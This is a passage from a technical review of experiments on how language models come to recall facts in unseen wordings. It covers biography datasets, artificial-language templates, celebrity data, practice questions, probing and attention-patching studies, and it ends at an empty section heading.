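The results from the biographies and the artificial language are consistent if recall depends on the number of wordings in which a model sees a fact. Five wordings worked in the biographies, and five of ten templates worked in the artificial language after enough training, though one or two often failed. The results conflict if recall depends on the share of available wordings, because a tenth was enough in the biographies but too little in the artificial language.

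In a smaller experiment, however, Behnia and colleagues reduced the artificial language to three templates and three facts, with random filler. A one-layer model learned to recall facts perfectly in unseen templates if each fact had appeared in two of the three templates, but failed if each had appeared in only one.

The table sets these results beside the main ones. The last column but one gives the average number of facts that share a template.

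| Experiment | Templates per fact | Pool | Share | Facts per template | Recall in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, shuffled | about 5 | about 50 | 10% | about 10,000 | 96.6% |
| Artificial language, fixed slots | 1 | 10 | 10% | 10 | High, slightly delayed |
| Artificial language, varied slots | 1 | 10 | 10% | 10 | Severe errors |
| Artificial language, varied slots | 2 | 10 | 20% | 20 | Severe errors |
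| Small version, one layer | 1 | 3 | 33% | 1 | Fails |
| Small version, one layer | 2 | 3 | 67% | 2 | Perfect |

The number of templates per fact does not predict on its own whether the model will recall facts in unseen templates. Two templates per fact were enough in a pool of three but too few in a pool of ten. The share of the pool in which each fact appears does not predict recall on its own either. The model failed when each fact appeared in a third of a three-template pool, whereas in the main experiments severe errors occurred only when facts appeared in a fifth of the templates or less.

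Behnia and colleagues also kept each fact in a single template and enlarged the pool of templates. With three templates, a four-layer model did better than the one-layer model, but it failed with five. The number of facts and the length of the sequences grew along with the number of templates, and either could have caused the failure, so the result doesn't establish that a larger pool makes recall harder.

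In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) prove for a simplified model that stored facts are easier to extract after fine-tuning on questions when each fact has more wordings, and harder to extract when the pool of wordings is larger. They found the same trends in experiments with GPT-2 and a small Llama model on facts from the question set PopQA.

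In their account, fine-tuning works if the facts in the practice questions have together appeared in enough of the pool, so many practice questions can make up for few wordings per fact. Allen-Zhu and Li had 50,000 people in their practice half. Even with one biography per person, each template would have been used for about 1,000 of them, so poor coverage probably does not explain the 9.7%. The standard order of the sentences is a more likely reason. Xu and Chen's training sentences contain only one fact each, so their model could not have learned to predict one attribute from another.

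### Other differences between the experiments

Shuffled order may explain much of the success with five wordings. In the artificial language, recall was worst when the positions of facts varied between templates and each fact had appeared in only one or two templates. Shuffling a biography puts each fact in several positions, at different distances from the name, so it adds the kind of variety that was missing in those cases, even when the wording stays the same. The comparison is imperfect because a sequence in the artificial language contains only one fact, so the model has no other attributes from which to predict it.

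Each template appears with about a thousand times more examples in the biographies than in the artificial language at its lowest diversity level. A biography template appears with about 10,000 people if each person has five wordings, while a template in the artificial language appears with ten facts. Ten examples may be too few for a model to learn how a template works regardless of the fact. The small version of the experiment is a partial counterexample, since two facts per template were enough there, but that model had only three facts to learn.

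Fine-tuning on questions could also make up for a lack of wordings. Behnia and colleagues treat the questions as another family of templates, which the model sees with half of the people and must apply to the rest. On this view, the biography test also uses unseen pairs of people and templates. But the model practices the question format intensively just before that test, and it gets no such practice in the artificial language.

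The timing of this practice matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions about half the people into training from the start. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, although each of those people had only one biography in the standard order. So one wording can be enough for a fact if the model practises extracting other facts while it learns.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* compares fine-tuning on requests for facts with fine-tuning on extra paraphrased statements. After training on plain statements alone, the model gave no correct answers to the list prompt "- Capital of X:". When the researchers rewrote 5% of the facts as requests in five other forms, leaving the tested facts as statements, accuracy on that prompt rose to 38.1%. Rewriting 20% raised it to 74.4%. Adding paraphrased statements for 5% of the facts instead raised it to only 0.3%. In this case,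 the model lacked experience with requests, and paraphrased statements did not provide it.

The tests differ in how many wordings the model must handle. Allen-Zhu and Li ask for each attribute in one fixed form, so the model needs only one reliable way to get from the name to the answer. Its 96.6% accuracy on these questions does not show how well it would complete the other 45 or so biography templates for each attribute. In the artificial language, at a diversity level of 0.1, the model has to recall each fact in all nine remaining templates.

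### Evidence from 2026

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the biography experiments as evidence that "even 5 augmentations are enough", although five wordings without shuffling gave only 41% in those experiments. The paper itself uses 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, to come closer to natural text.

Several other studies from 2026 address the question but compare only a few amounts of rewording. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a method that writes facts about a user into a model through small, direct edits to its weights. In a test of four facts, with one phrasing written in for each, the model answered correctly for half of the new phrasings. Success ranged from four phrasings out of five for one fact to one out of five for another, depending on whether the new phrasing ended in the same words as the original. With all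 five phrasings written in, the model was always right, but no new phrasings were left to test. Direct editing may also generalise differently from ordinary training.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* found that the advantage of adding nine paraphrases to a document, rather than repeating it, shrank as the batch size (the amount of text a model processes between weight updates) grew. For two model sizes, it became a slight disadvantage on single facts at a batch size of 256. This could explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, with a batch size of 96, found large gains from rewording, while Chang and colleagues, with 2,048, did not.

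The same study finds that the kind of rewriting can matter more than the amount. Its texts are scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. In one experiment, the researchers resumed the original training of a seven-billion-parameter model, using large batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts was 37.2% when the original documents were repeated and 37.5% with nine paraphrases. It rose to 42.3% when blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material replaced the original documents, with the total amount of text held equal.

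When the model had to complete a statement with the document's own words, however, it gave those words a lower probability after training on these new genres alone than after repetition. A mixture of paraphrases and new genres did best on that test. So the kind of variety that looks most useful can depend on how one measures recall, even when the training text is the same.

Comparing results across studies will not show how the number of templates affects recall. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) trains on biographies with five templates per attribute, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) uses 100. But the first studies training with low-precision numbers and the second studies adding facts to a trained model, so their models and training differ in many other ways.

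### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could vary the number of wordings per fact and the size of the pool independently, while keeping the total number of exposures constant. Suppose each person's biographies use five wordings from a pool of 10, 50 or 200. If only the number of wordings matters, recall should be equally good for all three pools. If only the share of the pool matters, recall should get worse as the pool grows, but it should be the same for one wording out of 10, five out of 50 and 20 out of 200.

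With a larger pool, each template is also used for fewer people. If there are 100,000 people with five wordings each, the average falls from 50,000 people per template in a pool of 10 to 2,500 in a pool of 200. Repeating the experiment with populations of different sizes would show whether the number of people per template affects recall.

Each combination would need one run with the sentences in a fixed order and one with a new order at every exposure. The researchers should then test every model before fine-tuning, on biography templates it had not seen with that person, and again after fine-tuning on questions, this time with questions. If five wordings were enough only for the questions, the likely reason would be practice with the question format. If they were enough only with shuffling, the number of wordings would matter less than the variety of text before the fact.

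The experiment would be cheaper to run with the artificial language, because its models are small enough to train on the free version of Google Colab, an online service for running code. Each fact would appear in five templates, drawn from pools of 10, 50 and 100.

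## Must every fact be seen in varied text, or only some?

In most of the experiments described so far, every fact appeared in the same number of wordings. In ordinary text, thousands of differently worded pages give the birthplace of a famous person, while most people's birthplaces appear in one or two. In several experiments, varied text about some people, or practice questions about them, also helped a model recall facts about others who appeared in only one training text. If each fact needed varied text of its own, a model could recall only the well-documented ones in new contexts.

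### Well-documented people help the rest

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more invented people, whom they call celebrities, to their set of biographies. Each celebrity had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, while each of the original 100,000 people kept just one. No name occurred in both groups. They trained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities, and then asked it about the original group.

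Accuracy on the people with one biography was 86.8% when the model was also trained on the celebrities and 4.4% when it wasn't, although the text about these people was the same in both cases. The 4.4% comes from the version in which the program shuffles the sentences of each ordinary biography once; with the standard order, accuracy was 9.7%. Fine-tuning on half of the ordinary people instead of the celebrities made a negligible difference, so extra training on questions does not explain the gain.

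The model may even have seen the ordinary biographies less often than before. If training lasted the usual 80,000 steps, five celebrity biographies for every ordinary one would cut the exposures per ordinary person from about 540 to about 90. (Allen-Zhu and Li put the celebrities' share of the text at one sixth, but five biographies against one would make it five sixths, so the figure is probably a slip.)

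A second version used biographies written by a Llama model, which vary more in style and add invented details such as promotions and hobbies. Including the celebrities raised accuracy on the others from 10.0% to 76.3%, or to 82.2% when both groups' biographies repeated the full name throughout.

A likely reason is that the celebrities' varied biographies lead the model to attach each attribute to the name, and it seems to do the same for people with only one biography. Consistent with this, Allen-Zhu and Li's probes could read these people's attributes from the model's internal state earlier in the biography when the training data included celebrities.

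The benefit depends on the two groups' biographies having a similar form. Shuffled celebrity biographies helped less when the ordinary biographies kept the standard order. They also helped less when only the ordinary biographies repeated the full name.

Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with WikiBook, a 16-gigabyte collection of English Wikipedia and books, which supplied half of the training sequences. The model's English improved, but it still did poorly on questions about the invented people. Wikipedia contains many biographies of real people, so the training text did include some varied biographies, but they were a small part of it and written in a different style.

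This seems to conflict with *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, where, with large batches, repeating a document worked almost as well as paraphrasing it. The researchers suggest that larger batches mix more general text into each update, which limits overfitting to the repeated document. So general text may keep repetition from damaging a large pretrained model without teaching a small new model to attach facts to names.

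### Facts stated in two languages

The celebrity experiment tests recall with questions, whereas Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, tested whether learning some facts can help a model recall others when it only completes statements. They divided a set of templates into two artificial languages with no words in common except names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in every template of both languages. The rest appeared in only one language, and the researchers tested the model on them in the other.

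One study trained many small transformers from scratch on facts in two languages, varying the share of facts stated in both from 0 to 30%. All the models recalled facts with over 99% accuracy in new templates in the same language. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100% and tended to rise with the share of facts stated in both. One model with a share of 30% reached 100%, so it could recall the remaining 70% of the facts in a language in which it had never seen them.

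Some models transferred facts between the languages even when no fact appeared in both. According to Blum and colleagues, whether this happens depends on how well the language predicts the answer. If Aarhus appears mostly in the first language and Porto mostly in the second, the model can use the language to guess the city before it has learned anything about individual people, and it tends to store facts separately for each language. Stating some facts in both languages makes the language less predictive of the answer.

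To test this explanation, they added new facts, each in one language only. In one dataset, the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages, while in another, the same number of additions worsened the existing imbalance. Transfer was consistently worst in the unbalanced dataset, and balancing improved it even with no shared facts. Neither using ten times as many facts nor training ten times as long helped.

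So a fact does not always need to appear in a second wording. A model can also learn from the rest of the text that wording does not reliably predict the answer. But these languages are only sets of templates, and names are spelled the same in both, which makes transfer easier than between real languages such as Greek and English.

### Frequent people and rare people

In real text, celebrities are mentioned more often and in more varied wording than other people. Zucchet and colleagues varied only the number of exposures, because they used new wording for every person's biography each time it appeared.

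Their models first learned how common each attribute value was. Performance then stalled on a plateau before the models began to learn about individuals, and the plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people. The researchers made some people more common than others by drawing the i-th person with probability

p(i) ∝ i^(−α).

Everyone is equally common at α = 0, while at α = 0.7 the most common person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth most common. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a few very common people.

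After the plateau, equal frequencies work better than uneven ones, because the model learns the rarest people last and this limits its recall across the whole population. The best compromise was therefore a more uneven distribution when training was short or the population was large, since the plateau then took up a larger share of training.

Changing how often each person appears as training proceeds avoids much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a subset of people first and then on all 128,000, and it predicted 94.9% of their attributes correctly. A model trained on only 83,000 people predicted 97.7% of those people's attributes correctly, but that is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

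Zucchet and colleagues also tried a celebrity group that appeared more often, and it brought benefits similar to those of the gradual distribution. They regard this as a partial explanation of Allen-Zhu and Li's result. It cannot be the whole explanation, because even without celebrities, Allen-Zhu and Li's model had memorised the biographies with over 99% accuracy. It was therefore past any plateau, yet it answered only 4.4% of the questions correctly. People who appear often in the training data can speed up learning, but in that experiment the celebrities also changed what the model could do with text it had fully learned.

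Fine-tuning can improve a model's recall of people who appeared less often in earlier training. In another run, 8,000 of the 128,000 people were eight times as common as the rest, and the model correctly predicted about half of the attributes of the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on these rarer people raised that to nearly 70%, without the rapid loss of earlier knowledge that occurred when the researchers fine-tuned on entirely new people.

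### Practice questions during training

Mixing questions about half the population into training from the start also helps people who have just one biography. It raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, as the previous section described. The table compares this with the celebrity results. The third column gives accuracy without the added data, when questions appeared only in fine-tuning.

| Addition to training | People tested | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
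|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | One biography, shuffled once | 4.4% | 86.8% |
| Celebrities | One biography by Llama | 10.0% | 76.3% |
| Questions about the other half | One biography, standard order | 9.7% | 86.6% |
| Questions about the other half | One biography by Llama | 10.0% | 77.7% |

Both additions give the model some people whose facts appear in more than one form. Each celebrity has several different biographies, and each person in the practice half has a biography and a set of questions. When training included the questions, varying the biographies made little further difference.

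The benefit required many questions. They made up 80% of the training text, and smaller shares gave lower accuracy, especially when the biographies were unvaried. By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the training text for the original Llama models came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

The model also learned in an unusual order. It first learned to answer the practice questions, then became better at predicting the biographies of the same people. It learned the biographies of the other half of the people and began to answer questions about them only some time later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers and looks up the answers in a textbook.

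A similar order helps models that have already had ordinary pretraining. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that training on questions before new documents works best if the model learns the question-and-answer pairs before it is trained on the documents they are about. In the usual order, documents first and then questions, a model correctly answered about 30% of questions on the test documents.

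### Memorising first and practising later

One experiment suggests that practice can still work when it comes after the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 for each of five relations: author, capital, mother, place of education and category. They wrote the facts without natural wording, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new, meaningless token that stands for the relation. Each relation had its own token.

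In the first phase, the model trained on these strings up to 20 times. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned it on some of the same facts in ordinary language, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and then tested it on ten other wordings for each relation. With 50 facts per relation and a single training prompt, one pass raised accuracy on these wordings from 36% to 76%.

Even less practice could be enough. In a test with 100 facts about authors, the model practised on one fact in one wording eight times and then reached 76% accuracy on the new wordings. This worked only if the model had first memorised the facts thoroughly. When the researchers shortened the first phase from 20 passes to three, accuracy after practice on 50 author facts fell from 98% to 35%.

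Variety still mattered in the second phase. The next table gives accuracy on new wordings after ten passes of memorisation and one of practice, averaged over the five relations.

| Facts practised per relation | One prompt | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 79.2% | 94.8% |

In the second phase, training on ten facts in ten wordings worked better than training on all 100 in one wording, so not every fact needs to appear in varied text. Ordinary fine-tuning, which skips the memorisation phase and teaches all 100 facts in natural language, reached at most 55% with one prompt and 91% with ten. Memorising first therefore made the largest difference when the wording did not vary.

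The control prompts show that the scoring is lenient. An answer counts as correct if the target appears anywhere in the model's output, which is at least 50 tokens long. Wu and colleagues also gave the model a multiple-choice test with 100 options, where guessing would score 1%. The figures below are averages over five runs, before and after practice on 50 facts with one prompt.

| Prompt | Target in generated text | Multiple choice |
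|---|---|---|
| The training prompt | 52% → 95% | 70% → 90% |
| Ten new wordings | 38% → 75% | 35% → 57% |
| The name alone | 100% → 97% | 38% → 46% |
| The name and unrelated small talk | 3% → 26% | 17% → 21% |

After the first phase, the model always produced the target when given only the name, even though it gave the target almost no probability of coming directly after the name. It presumably wrote the meaningless token first and then the target. It may have reached some of its correct answers to real questions the same way. After the second phase, the model also produced the target in 26% of cases when the text after the name asked only about the weather, weekend plans or a favourite colour. The improvement on real questions was larger, so the model learned something about their meaning, but the 75% figure overstates how selectively it recalled the facts.

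The probability of the target is a stricter measure. For facts left out of the second phase, it rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the training prompt, but only from about zero to 0.17 with the new wordings. The model could answer questions about these facts much more reliably in the practised wording than in a new one.

Two further controls changed the first phase. When the model memorised the pairs with no token between them, the second phase hardly raised the probability of the target after the training prompt and did not help with new wordings. When the model memorised them in an ordinary sentence, it could learn a second wording, but it got worse at the first and less accurate on others. The meaningless token seems to act as a label that the second phase can connect to a question without disrupting a wording the model has already learned.

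Wu and colleagues ran both controls only on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated the main experiment, with 50 facts and one prompt, on eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All eight improved on all three measures. The method also worked with prompts in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, but recall failed when they translated the names as well.

A related experiment shows that memorising a pair of people does little to determine which relation the model will state between them. The model memorised facts of the form "A is the mother of B" and was then trained on half of them in a form saying that A abused B. It extended the abuse claim to the other half while still answering questions about mothers correctly.

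### Why practice failed after the biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning resembled the second phase of Wu and colleagues' method. In both, a model that had memorised facts in one form was then trained on some of them in another. But when Allen-Zhu and Li's model had first been trained on unvaried biographies, fine-tuning it on questions about 50,000 people left its accuracy on the remaining people at 9.7%.

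The closest comparison is with the 95% that Wu and colleagues' model reached on its training prompt, because Allen-Zhu and Li also tested their model on the same questions used in training. A pretrained model's ability to treat "Who wrote …?" and "The author of … is" as the same question cannot explain the gap, because it helps with new wordings and Allen-Zhu and Li's test had none. Wu and colleagues' more lenient scoring probably explains some of the gap, since Allen-Zhu and Li accepted only exact answers, but it is unlikely to explain most of it because the probability of 0.79 does not depend on that scoring.

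The length of the text is a more likely explanation. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name and the token come before the target, so the model cannot predict the target from other attributes. In a biography in the standard order, it can use earlier attributes to predict every attribute except the date of birth. Accuracy on birth dates was 33%, well above the average but far below 95%, so removing the other attributes probably does not close the gap by itself.

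A theoretical result from Xu and Chen helps explain why practice can carry over when each text states a single fact. In their simplified transformer, frequent facts appear in K different wordings and rare facts in only one, all drawn from a pool of R wordings. The model then practises a question format on n of the frequent facts. Under idealised conditions, its error rate on the facts it did not practise, including the rare ones, is at most

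R · exp(−nK² / 2R²).

The model needs to connect the question only with wordings, not with every fact, and any fact stored under one of those wordings becomes available. Practising on a film that appeared with both "was directed by" and "hails from" helps with every other film that appeared with either. Because the formula squares K, the number of wordings per frequent fact, using five wordings instead of one reduces the practice needed by a factor of 25. For a pool of 50 wordings, the bound is about 0.2% with either 2,000 practised facts in five wordings each or 50,000 in one.

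By this formula, Allen-Zhu and Li's model had enough practice, so the theory does not explain why it failed. The theory does fit their finding that celebrities help most when their biographies resemble everyone else's, since practice cannot help the model recall facts stored under wordings that the practice never covers.

Xu and Chen trained GPT-2 from scratch on short sentences about films and their directors. Their experiments show that practice on some facts can carry over to others without ordinary pretraining. Varied text helped even though each sentence was short.

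Pretraining could also help because ordinary text is full of well-documented people, so a pretrained model may have already learned to attach new facts to names, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned to do from the celebrities. The evidence for this is mixed. The pretrained model in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* had practice questions, but it reached only about 30% after training on whole documents. Jang and colleagues' pretrained model learned fictional capitals from short sentences, but it still needed practice with requests before it could answer the list prompt.

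How pretraining affects particular facts may matter more than whether it took place. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can use to draw further conclusions, from inert facts, which it can recall but not build on in a given task. The researchers fine-tune a model on an arbitrary new association, such as Paris with "crab", and check whether it extends the association to a related case, such as Munich. Facts supported this extension better if a simple linear formula could read them from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Being readable in this way predicted success better than recall did, even after the researchers controlled for how often the subject appeared in text.

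## What changes inside the model when contexts vary?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as a person's employer, from the vectors inside a model. They keep the model's weights frozen or nearly frozen, and the classifier is too simple to do much computation, so its accuracy roughly measures how easily the answer can be read from the model's state at a given point in the text. A probe cannot show that the model uses this information, so researchers have also replaced parts of a model and measured the effect on recall.

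### When a fact becomes readable

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each trained model the biographies it had learned and probed it at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At each point, they used a linear classifier on the last hidden layer to predict the first token of each attribute still to come. The only change to the model was a very small adjustment to its embedding layer to let it adapt to the new task.

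At the earliest point, the model has read the name and a few words such as "was born on", but none of the attributes. If the probe can identify the employer there, the model has linked the employer to the name. If the probe can identify it only later, the model may be using the shortcut described earlier and predicting the employer from other attributes.

With one biography per person in the standard order, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 99.5%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 1.5%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was 99.9% accurate before any attribute had appeared.

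| Biographies | Birth city readable at the earliest point | Employer readable at the earliest point | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standard order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled once | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

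Rewording without shuffling helped the probe with the birth city, which comes second in the standard order, but hardly helped with the employer, which comes fifth. With five shuffles, the probe could read the employer almost at once.

The results for a single shuffle look inconsistent because the probe did better than with the standard order, but accuracy on questions fell. After the shuffle, about one biography in six begins with the employer, and at the earliest point in those biographies the model has already read words such as "had a job at". If the probe succeeded only for these people, its accuracy would be about 17%, so most of the 21.4% may reflect the familiar opening of a memorised text.

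Allen-Zhu and Li ran another probe on inputs containing only a person's full name, to remove the influence of the surrounding words. Across the different versions of the training text, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. The researchers changed the training text while keeping the model and the length of training the same, so the effect of rewording and shuffling on both measures is causal. The link between the two measures is only a correlation, because no experiment changed whether the model encoded a fact at the name while leaving the training text alone.

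Another dataset kept the sentences in three ordered pairs (birth date then birth city, university then major, and employer then city of work) and shuffled only the pairs. The probe predicted the later attribute in a pair much more accurately once the earlier one had appeared. So a model can still learn the shortcut of attaching one attribute to another when the rest of the biography varies. This helps explain why the city of work, which the employer completely determines, was the hardest attribute to recall in most versions.

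Reading in both directions does not solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. It answered questions about birth dates and majors well but did poorly on the other attributes. In "Bellevue, WA", the state is a strong clue to the city, and the model learned to connect the two words with each other instead of with the person. The name-only probe again recovered much the same attributes that the model could answer questions about.

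Some support comes from pretraining on ordinary text. *Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of models for studying memorisation, including two trained on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrased biographies. In a multiple-choice test that supplied the full text before a personal detail, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was 89% accurate, while a model trained on the original biographies was 100% accurate. But when the test supplied only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better. This reversal depended on the form of the test and the size of the model, so it is weaker evidence than that from the controlled biographies.

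### How attention comes to select the name

Zucchet and colleagues examined how the link to the name forms during training. During the plateau before the models learn about individuals (the second of the three learning phases described earlier), the attention layers were changing even though the loss hardly moved.

Their explanation is that what the model learns from an error depends on where its attention falls. Suppose the text says Talbot was born in Aarhus, but the model gives "London" a high probability. To learn the fact, the model has to change what it computes at her name, but the error occurs several words later, and the correction reaches the name mainly through attention. If attention at that point falls mostly on "was born in", training mostly changes how the model processes those words. That can teach it which cities are common, but not who comes from which city. Once attention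 falls on the name, each error corrects what the model has stored about the person.

If this is right, a new model should learn faster when it starts with good attention patterns. An attention pattern is the set of numbers that determines how much each position draws on every earlier position. To test the idea, Zucchet and colleagues used a method called attention patching:

1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different stages.
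2. They started again from the same initial weights and gave the new model and one saved copy the same text.
3. At every layer, they replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of the saved copy, while the new model learned everything else itself.

The new model learned faster when its attention patterns came from a copy of the reference model saved later in the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. Patterns from very early in training, at 500 and 1,000 steps, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model had learned to attend to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps predict common values but directs corrections away from the name.

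The researchers set the attention patterns themselves, so this is causal evidence that the patterns control how long the plateau lasts. Zucchet and colleagues describe their evidence about what the patterns do as "purely correlational". Attention from the attribute to the name rose during the plateau, as the explanation predicts, but a high attention weight has no effect if, for example, the vector it multiplies is zero.

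The same three phases appeared in a model that replaced attention with a recurrent design, which passes information along the text one token at a time. So the delay is not specific to transformers. It seems to arise whenever a model must learn to carry information from the name to the answer before it can store facts efficiently.

The patching experiment used only models trained on varied text, so it shows how a model learns to use the name when contexts vary, but not what happens when they do not. If attributes always appear in the same order, a model might keep attending to the earlier ones, because they predict the answer as well as the name does. Researchers could test this by transferring attention patterns from a model trained on shuffled biographies to one learning from unshuffled biographies.

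### Replacing parts of a model

Behnia and colleagues ran a similar transfer between high and low diversity in their artificial language. They used the structure in which both the filler and the slot positions vary, because low diversity harms every measure there.

The researchers first tested whether a model trained at a DIV of 0.1 had the right information in its last hidden layer but converted it badly into predictions. They reset the unembedding layer to random weights and retrained it at a DIV of 0.9, with the rest of the model frozen. Performance on unseen pairs improved only marginally. Evidently, the facts and templates were not separated well enough in the last hidden layer for a new unembedding layer to recover the facts.

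In the reverse experiment, they froze the body of a model trained at a DIV of 0.9 and retrained only its unembedding layer at 0.1. The model then performed perfectly on pairs left out of the retraining. One template per fact is therefore enough to train the output layer if the vectors it receives are already good. However, the frozen body had already been trained on most of the test pairs, because its training included each fact in nine of the ten templates. The result does not show that training on one template per fact could produce such a body.

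Low-diversity training also degrades good vectors. When the researchers unfroze the body and continued training the whole model at a DIV of 0.1, its performance on unseen pairs dropped. A one-layer model that started with perfect scores likewise got worse on facts, positions and filler.

To find out which parts cause the failure, Behnia and colleagues trained new models at a DIV of 0.1 with some parts taken from a model trained successfully at 0.9. They copied and froze the weights of the embedding, feed-forward or unembedding layers. For attention, they used the patching method of Zucchet and colleagues. The facts, templates and initial weights were the same for both models. The table gives the results for unseen pairs after 10,000 steps.

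| Parts taken from the high-diversity model | Factual accuracy | Position accuracy | Statistical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 54.5% | 0.74 |
| Feed-forward layers | 36.7% | 57.1% | 0.64 |
| Unembedding layer | 60.0% | 58.8% | 0.75 |
| Attention patterns | 32.0% | 97.1% | 0.17 |
| Embedding layer | 5.4% | 99.4% | 0.01 |
| Embedding and unembedding layers | 88.8% | 99.5% | 0.00 |
| Attention patterns and unembedding layer | 83.5% | 99.1% | 0.11 |
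| All three | 96.3% | 99.9% | 0.00 |

Good embeddings or good attention patterns nearly eliminated position errors and greatly improved the filler, but neither fixed recall. With good embeddings alone, the model almost always put a fact token in the right slot and continued the filler correctly, but named the right target only 5.4% of the time.

The fall from 47.6% to 5.4% is large, but the 47.6% probably includes many cases where the model gave the right target in the wrong place. With good embeddings, the model found the slot but may have chosen the target partly from the template. At a DIV of 0.1, each template occurs with only about ten facts, so the template narrows down the answer in training but misleads the model when a fact appears in a template it wasn't paired with. If this explanation is right, most of the model's wrong answers should be targets it saw with that template in training.

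Behnia and colleagues report that a good unembedding layer alone sped up learning, raising factual accuracy to 60.0% at 10,000 steps, but did not fix the recall failure by the end of training at 30,000 steps. Recall improved greatly only when they combined this layer with good embeddings or good attention patterns. They conclude that the unembedding layer and the vectors that feed it have to develop together.

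They also say that no set of good parts restores recall unless it includes the unembedding layer. But in their own retraining experiment, a completely frozen body worked with an unembedding layer trained at low diversity. It might be more accurate to say that partial repairs fail. If the embeddings are good but the other layers are still learning, those layers can become tied to particular templates. A good unembedding layer seems to prevent much of this.

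These experiments are causal because the researchers changed one part of the model at a time, but it is less clear what the copied parts contribute. Every source and target in this language is a single token, so each source has its own vector in the embedding layer and each target has its own in the unembedding layer. Copying both layers from a model that has learned the same 100 facts may therefore transfer part of the facts, as well as a cleaner separation between facts and templates. A stronger test would copy the layers from a model trained on different facts, although new tokens would then need new vectors.

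The slow start at high diversity also comes from the unembedding layer, which the model has to learn at the same time as its other layers. When a good unembedding layer was fixed from the beginning, recall developed at the same pace at every diversity level, so spreading a fact over more templates does not seem to slow the rest of the model much.

### Clusters that do not guarantee recall

Another analysis by Behnia and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that low diversity produces poor vectors. They took the vector at the position of the source token from 250 sequences for every combination of fact and template. At each layer, they then measured whether vectors for the same fact lay close together. For each vector, the silhouette score is

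s = (f − e) / max(e, f),

where e is the average distance to other vectors with the same label and f is the average distance to the nearest group with a different label. If e is 2 and f is 8, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means that the groups overlap.

Behnia and colleagues calculated the score once with facts as labels and once with templates. At every level of DIV, the vectors clustered much more by fact than by template. Including unseen pairs made little difference, so the vector for Talbot in an unfamiliar template still lay near her other vectors. Higher diversity left the fact score roughly unchanged and reduced the template score to about zero or below. The researchers take this as a sign that the model abstracts the fact from the templates it saw in training.

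Yet these measurements come from the structure where only the positions of the slots vary, and recall fails severely there at low diversity. The vectors can cluster despite this failure partly because they were measured at the source position, where the model has just read the source token and different tokens start with different vectors. Even a model that had learned nothing about birthplaces could keep Talbot's vectors apart from everyone else's. Clustering at her name shows that the model can identify her, but recall also requires it to produce "Aarhus" at the target slot.

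The biography probes are a stricter test, because they check whether the employer can be decoded from the model's representation at the name. Probing for the target at the source position, or measuring clustering at the target slot, would give a better comparison with recall in the artificial language. The remaining clustering by template at low diversity may also matter. If later layers rely on even a small template-dependent part of the vector, an unfamiliar template can change the answer without moving the vector out of its cluster.

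The poor vectors in the retraining experiment also came from a different structure, where the filler varies too, and from the last layer before the output, so the two analyses do not directly contradict each other.

For the structure where only positions vary, the researchers also switched off each of the model's 16 attention heads in turn and measured how much the correct target's score fell for each fact. An attention head is a unit in an attention layer with its own attention pattern. At a DIV of 0.1, importance was spread widely across the heads, with none standing out for any fact. At 0.9, some heads were much more important than others for particular facts.

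Switching off a head is an intervention, so it shows that the head contributes to a given answer. But the test used only seen pairs, which both models recall well, so the claim that specialised heads help with unseen pairs is an inference from comparing the two models. Behnia and colleagues suggest that these heads store facts, but a head could have the same effect by carrying information stored in another layer.

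### Learning statements and questions together

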